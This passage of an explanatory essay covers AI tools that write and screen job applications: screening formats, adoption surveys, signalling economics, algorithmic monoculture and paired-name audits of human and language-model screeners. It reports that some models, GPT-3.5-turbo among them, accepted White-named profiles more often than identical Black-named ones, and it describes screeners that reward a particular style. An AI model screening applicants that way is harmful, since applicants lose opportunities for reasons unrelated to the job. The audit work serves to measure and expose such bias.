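# Bias and lost information when AI writes and screens job applications

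## How language models write and screen job applications

A language model is an AI system that can write and judge text after training on large amounts of it. Job applicants use language models to write résumés and cover letters, and employers use them to decide which applicants to consider further. An application can therefore go from the applicant's model to the employer's model before anyone at the company reads it. The writer model is the one an applicant uses to write or polish an application, and the screener is the one that rates, ranks, accepts or rejects applications for an employer.

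### From advertisement to shortlist

Suppose a company needs a payroll clerk. A manager lists the job's requirements, and someone in human resources (HR) turns the list into an advertisement, often with a model's help. Writing job postings is one of the most common uses of AI in recruiting, along with matching résumés to jobs and scheduling interviews, according to *AI in HR 2026* from SHRM, the main US professional association for HR staff.

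An applicant finds the advertisement, pastes it into a chatbot with an old résumé, and asks for a version that suits the job. The writer model rewords the applicant's experience in the advertisement's vocabulary, moves the relevant jobs to the top, and drafts a letter that mentions the company by name. An application's tailoring is how closely it fits a particular advertisement, and tailoring used to be slow. Gioino (2026), in *AI killed the cover letter*, quotes the economist Judd Kessler as saying that a good letter once took a few hours and now takes seconds or minutes. Kessler worries that the letter stops working as a signal, meaning something an employer can observe that separates stronger from weaker applicants.

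When applications take less effort, people can send more of them. Fortune (2025), citing *The New York Times*, reported that applications through LinkedIn rose by more than 45% in a year and averaged 11,000 a minute in June 2025, partly because of AI tools. AMOSA, the labour-market observatory of a group of Swiss cantons, surveyed almost 6,000 jobseekers and about 700 firms for *KI in Jobsuche und Recruiting* (2026). Regular AI users were 19% more likely than non-users to send 13 or more applications in four weeks, after adjustment for differences between the groups. But only 12% of the firms that receive AI-assisted applications reported a general rise in applications per vacancy.

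On the company's side, the application enters an applicant tracking system, the employer's database of candidates. Software parses the résumé, copying employers, dates and degrees into separate fields. Simple rules may then remove some applicants, such as those without a work permit. The screener compares each remaining application with the advertisement or a list of criteria and returns a judgement, which a recruiter uses to draw up a shortlist. A callback is a decision to take an applicant to the next step, such as a phone screen. Employers can also automate later steps. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) lists online assessments and behavioural analysis among the tools that employers use, along with CV filtering and suitability scoring.

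How much the recruiter does varies widely. A recruiter who opens only the twenty highest-scoring applications has in effect let the software reject the rest. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data-protection regulator, talked to more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026. The ICO's *Recruitment rewired* (2026) concludes that many employers with automated recruitment probably take some decisions without meaningful human involvement, which triggers extra legal safeguards. The employers volunteered and the ICO did not audit them, so the finding is good evidence that the practice exists, but not of how common it is.

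### What a screener returns

An employer can put the question to a screener in several ways.

The most familiar output is a score. The screener reads one application alongside the advertisement and returns a number, perhaps from 1 to 10, and the employer sorts by that number or sets a cut-off. Coarse scales produce ties. If 200 people are scored on a ten-point scale, many will get the same number, and something else, such as order of arrival, will determine whose application the recruiter opens first.

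Instead of asking for a numerical score, an employer can ask the model a yes-or-no question, such as whether the applicant should go on to a phone interview. The model judges each application separately, so it can pass everybody or nobody, and the employer has little control over the length of the shortlist.

A large language model (LLM) can also screen by comparing two applications and picking one. In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) write such a screener as a function *P*<sub>j</sub>(*c*, *c′*), which takes two candidates *c* and *c′* for a job *j* and returns *c*, *c′* or ⊥, where ⊥ means that the screener abstains and calls a tie. If *c* has every job-relevant qualification that *c′* has and at least one more, the screener should return *c*. If their relevant qualifications are identical, it should return ⊥, whatever else differs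 between them. A screener is valid if it meets both conditions, which means that it responds to job-relevant qualifications and ignores everything else. The conditions don't cover most real pairs, in which each candidate has a relevant qualification that the other lacks. Castleman and colleagues accept this limit because the right answer is indisputable for the pairs that the conditions do cover.

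Many systems in use do not allow ties (⊥). In this forced-choice format, the screener must pick a winner even when two candidates are equal. Neither choice is wrong for a single equal pair, so fairness has to be tested across many such pairs. If each pair compares a candidate from one group with a candidate from another, each group should win about half the time.

A ranking puts all the applications in order. The model can rank them directly if they fit into a single prompt, or software can assemble the order from scores or pairwise choices. The number of comparisons grows quickly if every pair is compared, because *n* applicants form *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, or 19,900 for 200 applicants. The employer then takes as many people from the top as there are interview slots, so the next person on the list does not get an interview, however small the difference.

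Text similarity works without any question to the model. An embedding model, which is a language model that turns a text into a long list of numbers, converts the advertisement into a list **a** and the résumé into a list **b**. The usual measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between them,

$$\text{similarity}(\mathbf{a},\mathbf{b}) = \frac{\mathbf{a}\cdot\mathbf{b}}{\lVert\mathbf{a}\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{b}\rVert},$$

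which equals 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and is lower for texts with less in common. Software sorts the applicants by this number. What it measures is resemblance, and a résumé that echoes the advertisement's phrases will tend to resemble it whether or not the applicant can run a payroll. Applicants whose writer model worked from the advertisement have an obvious advantage here.

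These formats can give different results for the same screener. A screener with a slight preference for one of two equally good applicants may still score both 7, or give both a yes, so the preference doesn't show. In a forced choice, that preference can decide the outcome.

### General-purpose models, vendors' products and older tools

Some employers screen applications with a general-purpose model, the same one anyone can use through a chatbot, and give it a few sentences of instruction. Castleman and colleagues suspect that many government agencies and smaller companies do this, but they call it a hypothesis because reliable figures are unavailable due to business secrecy. They add that individual recruiters seem to do it even without their employer's approval. Researchers can study this kind of screening fairly easily because they can buy access to the same models, though they have to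 guess what instructions employers use.

Other employers buy a screener from a hiring-software vendor, often as part of an applicant tracking system. The screener may use a well-known language model, but the vendor adds its own instructions, criteria and scoring rules, and sometimes data from earlier hiring. Testing the model alone therefore gives only indirect evidence about the product, which outsiders seldom get to test.

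Keyword filters are much older and don't use a language model. They look for particular words, so a filter set to "payroll" passes over an applicant who wrote "wages". The rule is crude, but an employer can read it and predict what it will do, which nobody can do with a language model. In game-based tests, applicants play short computer games, and software derives measures such as attention or willingness to take risks from the way they play. These tests include no applicant writing for a language model to improve. In the ICO's research on public attitudes, people were generally comfortable with automated filtering of CVs and warier of tools that profile behaviour.

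Surveys tend to call all of this "AI", so an employer who reports "AI screening" may mean a language model or a résumé parser that predates ChatGPT.

### How many applicants and employers use AI

Many job applicants use AI, and the share is growing. In spring 2025, the US National Association of Colleges and Employers (NACE) surveyed 1,479 students who were about to finish a bachelor's degree and found that 33% had used AI in their job search (*Student Concerns About AI Tempering Their Use of It in Job Search*, 2026). Of these users, 64.8% had used it for a cover letter and 61.6% for a résumé, or about a fifth of all the students in each case. Non-users cited ethical concerns (28.9%) more often than fear that an employer would find out (15.9%). A year later, NACE found that 46% of more than 1,860 graduating students had used AI in their job search (*Ready or Reluctant*, 2026).

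The Swiss figures are higher than those for the American students. AMOSA found that 65% of jobseekers had used AI in their search at least once and 34% used it regularly. Among people with a tertiary education, 83% had tried it. Most used it for writing, with 61% of all jobseekers having used it to draft, correct, translate or adapt their application documents. The gap with the American students may be due partly to the different population and partly to counting anyone who has tried AI even once. Firms in the same survey guessed that 39% of the applications they receive involve AI, but only one firm in ten actively checks.

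Employers report far less use, above all for screening. Only 13% of the Swiss firms used AI anywhere in recruiting, though almost a quarter of those with 250 or more staff did. Nearly all the firms that used AI had it write or improve job advertisements. Only 3.6% of firms used it to screen or preselect applicants, although many jobseekers assume this is already common. In Germany, Krzywdzinski and Wotschack report in *Zunehmender KI-Einsatz in der Arbeitswelt* that 18% of the workplaces they surveyed in 2025 regularly used AI for personnel work, which covers much more than hiring, and another 7% were piloting it.

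For the United States, SHRM's *AI in HR* (2025), a February 2025 survey of 2,040 HR professionals, gives figures of 43% for organisations using AI in any HR task, 51% for recruiting, and 44% for screening résumés. These cannot all be shares of the same total, because recruiting is itself an HR task. The 51% is probably a share of the organisations that use AI in HR, and the 44% a share of those that use it in recruiting, which is how SHRM's *Artificial Intelligence in HR* (2024) calculated its screening figure. If so, multiplying the three figures shows that roughly 10% of all the organisations screened résumés with AI, rather than 44%.

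SHRM asked again in December 2025 for *The State of AI in HR 2026*, and this time reported that 27% of the whole sample used AI in recruiting. The report gives the number of respondents as 1,908 in its main text but 1,722 in its note on method. It found that 39% of organisations used AI somewhere in HR, as did 60% of those with 5,000 or more employees. SHRM did not weight either survey to match American employers as a whole, so the drop from 43% to 39% is little evidence of a real decline.

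These figures are all well below the claim that about 90% of employers filter or rank candidates with AI, which Castleman and colleagues repeat with the word "allegedly". But a count of employers probably understates how often AI screens applicants, because large organisations are more likely to adopt these tools and receive more applications.

### Callback rates and percentage points

Most research on bias in screening compares two callback rates. The difference between them can be stated in percentage points or as a percentage of one of the rates. If 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply to the same company, and it calls back 100 of the men and 80 of the women, the rates are 10% and 8%. The callback gap is 2 percentage points. As a percentage, the women's rate is 20% lower than the men's, because 2 is a fifth of 10. Equivalently, the men's rate is 25% higher than the women's, because 2 is a quarter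 of 8.

The percentage difference also depends on the starting rate. If the company had called back 500 men and 480 women, the gap would still be 2 percentage points, but the women's rate would be only 4% lower than the men's. A gap in percentage points shows how many people out of every hundred the difference affects, while a percentage shows how large the difference is relative to the rate. Forced-choice tests start from a rate of about 50% and real vacancies often start from a much lower one, so a reader who confuses the two measures can easily mistake a small effect for a large one.

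When applicants use models to write applications and employers use models to screen them, three questions arise. The first is how to test whether a screener treats people differently because of their race or gender, for example by sending it applications that are identical except for the name. The second is whether screeners favour text written by a model over equally good text written by a person. The third is how much an employer can still learn about an applicant from the application.

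## What an application tells an employer when writing is cheap

Employers want to know how well each applicant would do the job, but an application can't show this directly. Claims of competence don't help much, because every applicant has a reason to make them. In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) explained how employers can still learn from what applicants do, as long as it is harder for weaker applicants than for stronger ones. Most economists who study AI-written applications start from this model, including some who think it fits résumés badly.

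### Spence's signalling model

Spence's main example was education, but a tailored cover letter can work the same way. Suppose applicants are either strong or weak, and they know which they are but the employer doesn't. A tailored letter costs a strong applicant 1 and a weak applicant 3. These costs include time and unpleasantness as well as money, and they might be higher for weak applicants because they have to search harder for something relevant to write about. The employer believes that people who send tailored letters are strong, and being thought strong is worth 2 to any applicant.

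A strong applicant who writes a letter comes out ahead by 2 − 1 = 1. A weak applicant would lose 3 − 2 = 1 by writing one, and so doesn't. Only strong applicants send letters, so the employer's belief keeps proving true. Spence calls such beliefs self-confirming, and a market that has settled into them is in equilibrium. The letter can separate the two groups without making anyone better at the job, because the gain of 2 outweighs the burden of writing for strong applicants (1) but not for weak ones (3).

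Suppose a language model cuts the effort of writing a letter to 0.1 for weak and strong applicants alike. At the old gain of 2, a weak applicant who sends a letter comes out 1.9 ahead, so everyone sends one. The gain shrinks once the employer learns that people with letters are no better than average. But if 30% of applicants are strong, and the employer still takes a missing letter as proof of weakness, a letter raises an applicant from "certainly weak" to "30% likely to be strong", which is worth 0.3 × 2 = 0.6. That is still more than 0.1, so everyone keeps sending letters, and the employer learns nothing from them. Spence also described how job requirements can persist in this way although they "convey no information", because any one person who ignores them is worse off. Kessler, the economist who worried that the letter would stop working as a signal, writes in Knowledge at Wharton that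 on one freelance marketplace a tailored letter has become a prerequisite and no longer sets an applicant apart.

Economists call messages cheap talk when they take no money or effort to send and the receiver can't check them. Cheap talk can be informative when both sides want the same thing. An applicant who can't work nights has good reason to say so, because a night job would suit neither side. But cheap talk doesn't reveal ability, since weak applicants also want to look strong. Cutting the time it takes to write a letter from an afternoon to ten seconds makes the letter nearly cheap talk. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) applies Spence's model to written proposals on the marketplace Freelancer.com and simulates the extreme case in which writing takes no effort and proposals signal nothing.

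In Spence's model, an employer can also discriminate against women without disliking them. Spence distinguished signals, which people can change, from indices such as race and sex, which he treated as fixed. Suppose that men and women are equally productive and have the same costs, but the employer expects 1.1 units of education from a productive man and 1.9 from a productive woman. Productive men then get 1.1 units, productive women get 1.9, and the employer's experience confirms both beliefs. If that employer received two applications with 1.5 units each, identical except for sex, it would judge the man productive and the woman unproductive.

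### How much a letter reveals

In practice some strong applicants don't bother with a letter and some weak ones do, so a letter changes the odds without settling the matter. Bayes' rule gives the chance that an applicant who sent a letter is strong:

$$P(\text{strong}\mid\text{letter})=\frac{P(\text{letter}\mid\text{strong})\,P(\text{strong})}{P(\text{letter})}.$$

In a hypothetical pool of 1,000 applicants, 300 are strong. Before AI, 80% of the strong applicants and 20% of the weak ones send a tailored letter. That makes 240 letters from strong applicants and 140 from weak ones, so 63% of the letters come from strong applicants. With AI, 95% of the strong and 85% of the weak send one. That makes 285 and 595 letters, and the strong applicants' share falls to 32%. An employer that interviews ten people with tailored letters would meet about six strong applicants before AI and about three after,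 the same as if it had chosen the ten at random.

The employer can still count a missing letter against someone. Before AI, 10% of the people without one were strong, and afterwards 12.5% are. But only 120 people now send no letter, down from 620.

Mutual information combines both cases into one number. It measures how much the employer's uncertainty falls, on average, when it sees whether there is a letter. The uncertainty about a yes-or-no question whose answer is yes with probability *p* is

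$$H(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p),$$

in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. Before looking for a letter, the employer's uncertainty about an applicant is *H*(0.3) = 0.881 bits. Mutual information is this figure minus the average uncertainty that remains afterwards:

$$I=H(0.3)-\big[P(\text{letter})\,H(P(\text{strong}\mid\text{letter}))+P(\text{no letter})\,H(P(\text{strong}\mid\text{no letter}))\big].$$

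With the figures from before AI, the term in square brackets is 0.645, so the letter supplies about 0.24 bits, which is 27% of the employer's uncertainty. With the later figures, the term is 0.865, and the letter supplies about 0.02 bits, or 2%. The percentages of people who send letters are invented, but the direction of the change depends only on weak applicants catching up with strong ones.

### Standing out at a higher standard

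Strong applicants can still separate themselves from weak ones when writing gets cheaper, provided that AI leaves them some cost advantage and they have room to write better letters than before. Suppose that applicants choose the quality of their letters, and that each unit of quality costs a strong applicant 1 and a weak one 3. If the gain is still 2, a standard of just over 0.67 units keeps weak applicants out, and meeting it costs a strong applicant about 0.67. If AI cuts the costs per unit to 0.2 and 0.3, the standard must rise to just over 6.7 units to keep weak applicants out, and meeting it costs a strong applicant about 1.33. Each unit of quality now costs strong applicants a fifth as much, but they spend twice as much in total. Their total cost is the gain multiplied by the ratio of the strong applicant's unit cost to the weak applicant's, so it approaches the whole gain of 2 as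 AI brings that ratio closer to 1.

Vaccari (2026) derives this effect in *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling*, using a model where applicants buy AI help from a provider. Easier imitation raises the standard that strong applicants must meet, and the extra work can outweigh what AI saves, even if employers still identify everyone correctly. Cetemen and Ozdenoren (2026) reach a similar result in *AI and the Market for Signals*, which models early-career work more generally. In their main case, the most able workers buy no AI output, but unless AI is very cheap they work harder than before because weaker workers' purchases have raised the standard. As the price of AI output approaches zero, even the most able workers end up no better off than the weakest, and no one benefits any longer from employers being able to tell workers apart.

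I doubt that cover letters leave much room for this kind of escalation, since one page can only get so good.

 

Spence pointed out that a difference in costs is not enough by itself for a signal to separate strong applicants from weak ones. He showed that if education came only in amounts of one or three units, one unit would not distinguish the productive group and three would cost that group more than it gained. Likewise, if employers can't tell a letter of 2 units from anything better, a weak applicant with AI can produce one that looks as good as any other at a cost of 0.6, so letters don't separate the two groups.

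Employers can turn to evidence that AI can't easily produce. Vaccari's model includes a second signal of this kind, such as a supervised work trial, which gives strong applicants a larger advantage in effort than writing does. They can stand out with the least effort by using the trial first and adding writing only if the trial is too short to deter weak applicants. However, trials take up employers' time, and in the model, making them modestly longer can still leave some weak applicants indistinguishable from strong ones.

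Kessler adds that a tailored letter used to show interest in the job as well as ability, because few people would spend hours on a job they didn't want. Having coffee with a current employee still shows interest, since the applicant can't spend that hour anywhere else. A recommendation keeps its value even if a chatbot typed it, because a former employer has to stand by it. In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) report that employers on Freelancer.com did shift towards judging applicants by their past work on the platform. All these substitutes favour people who already have a work history or contacts, so newcomers may be worse off than the letter's decline alone would make them.

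### Writing help as noise removal

On a rival view, help with writing reveals ability that bad writing would hide. If a good bookkeeper writes clumsy English, for example, employers may be unable to tell from her résumé that she is good at her job. van Inwegen, Munyikwa and Horton (2023), in *Algorithmic Writing Assistance on Jobseekers' Resumes Increases Hires*, call this the "clarity view" and model it. Their model drops Spence's central assumption by making the effort needed to write a good résumé vary from person to person independently of productivity. Strong applicants who make that effort reveal their strength, but no amount of effort makes a weak applicant look strong, because they lack the facts to support it.

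Suppose that 120 of the 300 strong applicants in the earlier example of 1,000 write well enough for the employer to recognise them as strong. Of the remaining 880 people, 180 are strong, or 20%. The résumé then provides 0.24 bits of information, the same as the tailored letter did before AI. If writing help doubles the number of recognisable strong applicants to 240, only 60 of the other 760 are strong, or 8%, and the information rises to 0.58 bits. Weak applicants lose out because there are now fewer strong people among the applicants the employer can't tell apart.

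If only some applicants get help with their writing, the signalling view and the clarity view both predict that employers will hire more of them. On the signalling view, good writing was a sign of ability, so employers will have mistaken weak applicants for strong ones and will be disappointed. If bad writing was just noise, as the clarity view holds, employers will have found good people they would have overlooked, and hires should suit their jobs as well as before or better. When everyone gets help, the number of jobs may barely change, but the signalling view predicts that strong applicants will lose jobs to weak ones, and the clarity view predicts the reverse.

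Researchers therefore can't decide between the two views by counting hires alone. They also need to know how well the new hires did. In a trial by van Inwegen and colleagues, employers hired more of the jobseekers who got writing help and rated them no lower, which favours the clarity view. But the tool in that trial corrected errors and suggested clearer wording, whereas a language model can also supply an applicant with relevant things to say. That casts doubt on the assumption that weak applicants can't look strong. Van Inwegen and colleagues themselves expect writing technology to "ruin" writing as a signal.

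Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright, in *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, fit both possibilities into one model. The quality of an application is

$$s = a + e_n + G\,e_g + \varepsilon,$$

where *a* is effort, *e*<sub>n</sub> is expertise, *e*<sub>g</sub> is the boost that this applicant gets from AI, and ε is noise. *G* is 1 if AI is available and 0 if it isn't. The employer cares only about *e*<sub>n</sub>, and the result depends on how the boost varies with expertise. Let expertise and noise each have a variance of 1 and the boost a variance of 2. Without AI, the application accounts for 50% of the variation in expertise. If the boost is unrelated to expertise, AI lowers this to 25%, because the boost acts as additional noise. If experts get much more out of AI, with a correlation of about 0.7 between boost and expertise, the figure rises to 67%.

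In experiments with job candidates and entrepreneurs, access to ChatGPT raised screening errors by 4% to 9% on average, but screening became more accurate for people from non-English-speaking countries. AI writing help can therefore make applications less informative for some applicants and more informative for others.

### More applications for the same jobs

When AI makes applications easier to write, people can also send more of them. Suppose 1,000 people compete for 100 jobs and each sends 10 applications, so each job attracts 100. If AI lets everyone send 30, each job attracts 300. The average chance that an application leads to a job falls from 1% to a third of 1%, but each person's overall chance stays at 10%. Nobody can safely go back to sending 10, because their chance of getting a job would fall to about a third of everyone else's.

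But at three minutes per application, the employer now needs 15 hours instead of five to read them all. Each additional application takes attention away from the others, which economists call congestion. Tuck School of Business' *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?* quotes Galdin as saying employers on Freelancer.com receive around 60 applications within a few minutes. Ordinary vacancies may be less crowded, since few of the Swiss firms in AMOSA's survey reported a general rise in applications.

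An employer who can't read every application has to skim or use a screener, and what the screener favors affects how people write. Two equally good applicants might compete for one interview, with a screener that scores a certain style slightly higher. If neither uses the style, each has a 50% chance. If only one does, that applicant wins. Both therefore adopt it, and each is back at 50%, having spent whatever time or money the change took. The employer can't learn anything about either of them from the style, but an equally good third applicant who writes differently will lose to both. This happens even if the employer never wanted the style and doesn't know that the screener favors it.

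Applicants may have more reason to game a screener when many employers use the same one. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, connect this worry to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. When screeners vary, real improvement can help an applicant more than a trick does, because it helps a little everywhere and the trick may work on only one screener. Hedden and Raghavan don't think this settles the matter, because an applicant can also pick one firm and learn to game its screener. They suggest averaging the scores of several different screeners, which would dilute any trick that works on only one, but they are unsure whether employers could do this in practice.

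### One screener at many firms

Algorithmic monoculture is the use of one algorithm by many decision-makers. Its most visible effect is correlated rejections. Suppose five firms each call back 20 of the same 100 applicants. If the applicants are equally good and the firms choose independently, an applicant's chance of hearing from nobody is 0.8<sup>5</sup>, or 33%. If all five firms use the same screener with the same cut-off, they call back the same 20 people, and the other 80 hear from nobody. The firms make 100 callbacks in either case. Real applicants differ in strength, so even independent firms would agree to some extent.

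Hedden and Raghavan dispute that monoculture, in which employers share a screener, shuts more people out of work. A firm whose first choice has taken another job moves down its list, so with a fixed number of jobs and applicants, the same number of people end up without one. Who they are may change, but it isn't obvious that a shared screener is more likely to exclude a whole race or gender, unless it is extremely biased. Even if no available screener is extremely biased, several different ones together can still leave a whole group without jobs by chance. Their argument is persuasive about the number of jobs, but it applies less to callbacks, which they think have little value for someone who doesn't get the job.

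Monoculture can also make firms hire worse people. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, study two firms that hire one candidate each, in random order. Each firm can use its own evaluator or a more accurate algorithm that is available to both. If both use the algorithm, the second firm must take the next name on the same list, with whatever mistakes the list contains. Its own evaluator would give it an independent ranking of the remaining candidates. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, under two conditions, the algorithm can be the better choice for each firm whatever the other does, even though both firms would hire better people on average if neither used it. The first condition is that when two independent rankings disagree about the best candidate, either ranking's first choice is better on average than its second. The second is that a firm does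 better when the firm ahead of it chooses less accurately, since better candidates are then left. The result resembles Braess's paradox, in which a new road makes everyone's journey slower.

The loss from sharing an algorithm can be small. In one example with three candidates, the total value of the hires is about 4% lower with the shared algorithm. In another, with three firms and four candidates, each firm gets 0.551 instead of 0.552. In other constructed cases, sharing turns a positive total negative, does no harm, or even helps. A sufficiently accurate algorithm is always worth sharing. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) puts a limit on the loss in a closely related model and concludes that monoculture is "not that bad".

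In *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture*, Baek, Bastani and Chen (2025) find a potentially much larger problem when firms choose whom to interview at the same time. In their model, all the firms see the same score *s* for each applicant, equal to the chance that the applicant passes an interview. If *n* firms interview the same person, and someone who passes one interview passes them all, each firm hires that person with probability *s*/*n*. A firm therefore has a 9% chance of making a hire if it joins nine others in interviewing an applicant with a score of 0.9, but a 50% chance if it alone interviews an applicant with a score of 0.5.

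Firms that all interview the top scorers therefore waste most of their interviews. If they take competition into account, they spread out, and one firm might interview the top tenth and the third tenth of applicants while skipping the second. When each firm can interview only a tiny share of the pool, spreading out multiplies the number of hires by close to the number of firms. The model exaggerates the benefit somewhat by assuming that everyone who passes an interview is equally valuable. A firm also needs to know how many rivals are interviewing each applicant, which is hard to work out from its own records. It could need hundreds of past cases just to choose correctly between two groups of applicants, so Baek and colleagues conclude that the platform supplying the scores would also have to publish the level of competition.

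## How paired-applicant tests work on people and on models

If an employer calls back fewer Black applicants than White ones, it may be discriminating, or the two groups may differ in ways that the employer sees and researchers don't. A paired test rules out the second explanation by submitting applications that differ in only one feature, such as the name. Researchers used these tests, also called correspondence audits, on human employers for about fifty years before trying them on language models.

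### From actors to résumés

British researchers were testing employers with written applications by 1970. In the United States, researchers often sent people instead. A White actor and a Black or Hispanic actor, matched on traits such as height, dress and dialect, would interview for the same job. Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004), in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?*, list the problems with this method. No two actors are exactly alike. Actors also know what the study is about, so they may unintentionally behave in ways that produce the expected result. And they are expensive, so a study has only a few pairs, and one badly matched pair can distort the results.

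Bertrand and Mullainathan created fictitious résumés from those of real jobseekers in Boston and Chicago and sorted them into stronger and weaker ones. In 2001 and 2002 they answered newspaper advertisements in both cities, usually sending two stronger and two weaker résumés to each. One stronger and one weaker résumé had distinctively Black names, such as Lakisha Washington, and the other two had distinctively White names, such as Emily Walsh. They took the first names from Massachusetts birth records and asked people in Chicago what race each name suggested. They dropped Maurice and Jerome because many people didn't recognise them as Black names.

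The résumés for one advertisement had to differ, since an employer would notice duplicates. But the names were assigned at random, so over thousands of applications the two groups of résumés were equally good on average.

Employers called back 9.65% of applicants with White names and 6.45% of those with Black names, with 2,435 applicants in each group. The White rate was 50% higher. Bertrand and Mullainathan estimate that a White name raised the callback rate about as much as eight more years of experience. A stronger résumé raised the rate by 2.29 percentage points for White names but only 0.51 for Black names, so the gap was wider among applicants with stronger résumés.

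They also counted the results by advertisement. Employers treated the two races equally in 1,166 of the 1,323 cases, mostly because they called none of the applicants. Employers favoured the White applicants in 111 cases and the Black applicants in 46.

In *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) ran a much larger experiment to measure how much discrimination differs between companies. They applied for entry-level jobs at 108 companies, nearly all of them Fortune 500 firms (the largest in the US) or subsidiaries of those firms, and aimed for 125 jobs per company, each in a different county. They sent each job up to four pairs of applications, with one Black and one White name in every pair, and left a day or two between pairs to avoid detection. In total, they sent 83,643 applications to 11,114 jobs.

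Kline and colleagues found that employers contacted 25.1% of applicants with White names and 23.0% of those with Black names within 30 days. The gap is 2.1 percentage points, or 9% of the Black rate. It is about two-thirds as large as the earlier experiment's gap in percentage points, but less than a fifth as large relative to the Black rate, because these companies contacted nearly three times as large a share of applicants.

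Discrimination varied widely between companies, which the average does not show. The 20% of companies that discriminated most accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. Men and women had almost the same contact rate overall only because some companies favoured men and others favoured women, so an average gap of zero does not rule out substantial discrimination.

An experiment like this tests a company's whole procedure, including any screening software. Kline and colleagues found that the gaps varied little depending on which outside firm powered a company's hiring website, so they doubt that screening algorithms explain the differences between companies.

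### Testing a model step by step

A test of a language model can follow the same design, with the model in the employer's place. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) bases its test closely on the experiment by Kline and colleagues.

They started with real advertisements for entry-level jobs, sampled to match the companies in that experiment, and had 6,006 left after dropping incomplete records. For each advertisement, they invented four candidates with schools and former employers that suited the area and industry. They then wrote two profiles for each candidate, making 24,024 pairs. The profiles in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White name. The names came from the two field experiments.

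The same prompt was used for every profile. It told the model to act as an HR manager and answer only yes or no to whether the candidate should go on to a phone screen. It then gave the company, job title, location and date of the advertisement, followed by the candidate's profile. The prompt didn't list the job's requirements, which a real employer would probably include. Gao and colleagues set the temperature, which controls how random a model's choice of words is, to zero so that a profile should get the same answer every time. They submitted each profile separately, collected 48,048 answers from each model, and compared the two answers within each pair.

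Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, used 801 real applications for teaching jobs in a Texas school district, including transcripts of video interviews. They made eight versions of each application, one for every combination of four races and two genders. Real applications are more realistic than invented profiles but contain many clues to the applicant's race and gender, so the researchers also had to change pronouns and colleges and remove any mention of a husband or wife. The models rated each version from 1 to 5.

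Gaebler and colleagues also checked whether the models could identify each applicant's intended race and gender from the name. In most cases, the answers were correct more than 90% of the time. Without this check, a gap of zero might only mean that the model hadn't associated the names with race.

### Why only discordant pairs count

The oldest model Gao and colleagues tested was GPT-3.5-turbo, which OpenAI released in 2023. It gave both profiles the same answer in 22,628 of the 24,024 pairs (94%). The other 1,396 pairs were discordant, meaning the model accepted one profile and rejected the other. It accepted only the White-named profile in 953 of them and only the Black-named profile in 443.

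These two numbers are enough to calculate the callback gap. Let *a* be the number of pairs in which the model accepted both profiles. It then accepted *a* + 953 White-named profiles and *a* + 443 Black-named ones, and *a* disappears in the subtraction:

$$\text{callback gap}=\frac{(a+953)-(a+443)}{24{,}024}=\frac{510}{24{,}024}=0.0212,$$

or 2.12 percentage points.

Could a gap of this size arise by chance? If the race a name suggests made no difference, a discordant pair would be equally likely to go either way, like the toss of a fair coin. In 1,396 tosses, one expects 698 heads, with a standard deviation of √1,396 / 2, or about 18.7. The actual count of 953 is 255 higher, which is more than 13 standard deviations. McNemar's test expresses the same comparison as a single number. If *b* and *c* are the two counts of discordant pairs,

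$$\chi^2=\frac{(|b-c|-1)^2}{b+c}=\frac{509^2}{1{,}396}\approx 186.$$

Subtracting 1 is a small correction for counts being whole numbers. Chance alone produces a value above 3.84 only 5% of the time, and almost never produces one as high as 186.

The pairs with matching answers aren't used to calculate McNemar's statistic, but they affect the size of the gap. If the same 1,396 discordant pairs had come from a test of only 2,402 pairs, the statistic would still be 186, but the gap would be 21 percentage points. In a very large test, even a trivial gap can be statistically significant.

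A model may change its answer after any change of name, so a discordant pair isn't necessarily a case of racial bias. Two White names would probably produce some discordant pairs too. The imbalance between the two counts, 953 and 443, suggests racial bias. The total still matters to applicants because in 5.8% of the pairs the outcome depended only on the name.

GPT-3.5-turbo accepted 91% of all profiles, many more than most employers could interview. Because it rejected so few, the gap of 2.12 points meant that it rejected Black-named candidates about a quarter more often than White-named ones (roughly 10% compared with 8%).

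This gap was about the same as the 2.1-point gap that Kline and colleagues found among human employers. Gao and colleagues describe the model's gap as larger, but they give the employers' gap as 1.6 points. That figure appears in the original paper as an estimate for one reference group of applicants, which may explain the confusion. None of the 13 newer models that Gao and colleagues tested significantly favoured White names.

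### Why pairs from one posting belong together

McNemar's test assumes that the pairs are independent. Suppose a researcher tests one pair for each of 100 postings and finds 20 discordant pairs that favour the White name and 10 that favour the Black one. The statistic is 9²/30, or 2.7, which could easily be chance. If the researcher submits every pair four times and gets the same answers, the counts rise to 80 and 40 and the statistic to 39²/120, or 12.7. The repeats add no new information, but they make the result look like strong evidence.

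The four pairs that Gao and colleagues made for each posting share a company, a job title and a location, though they aren't copies of each other. If something about a posting makes the model favour White names, the model may favour them in all four pairs. Statisticians call such a group of pairs a cluster.

One remedy is to resample whole postings. Gao and colleagues drew 6,006 postings at random from their 6,006, so that some came up several times and others not at all, and kept each posting's four pairs together. They calculated the gap, repeated this 2,000 times, and found that the middle 95% of results ran from 1.82 to 2.43 points. The usual formula for independent pairs gives the same interval to two decimal places, so clustering by posting made almost no difference here, though a researcher can't know that in advance. Kline and colleagues also treated the applications to one job as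 a cluster, and Gaebler and colleagues did the same with the eight versions of each real application.

Results also cluster by name, because the same names recur throughout a test. Adding postings doesn't add names, so if a group has only three names and the model responds unusually to one of them, the group's average will be off no matter how many pairs the test includes.

### What is easier with a model

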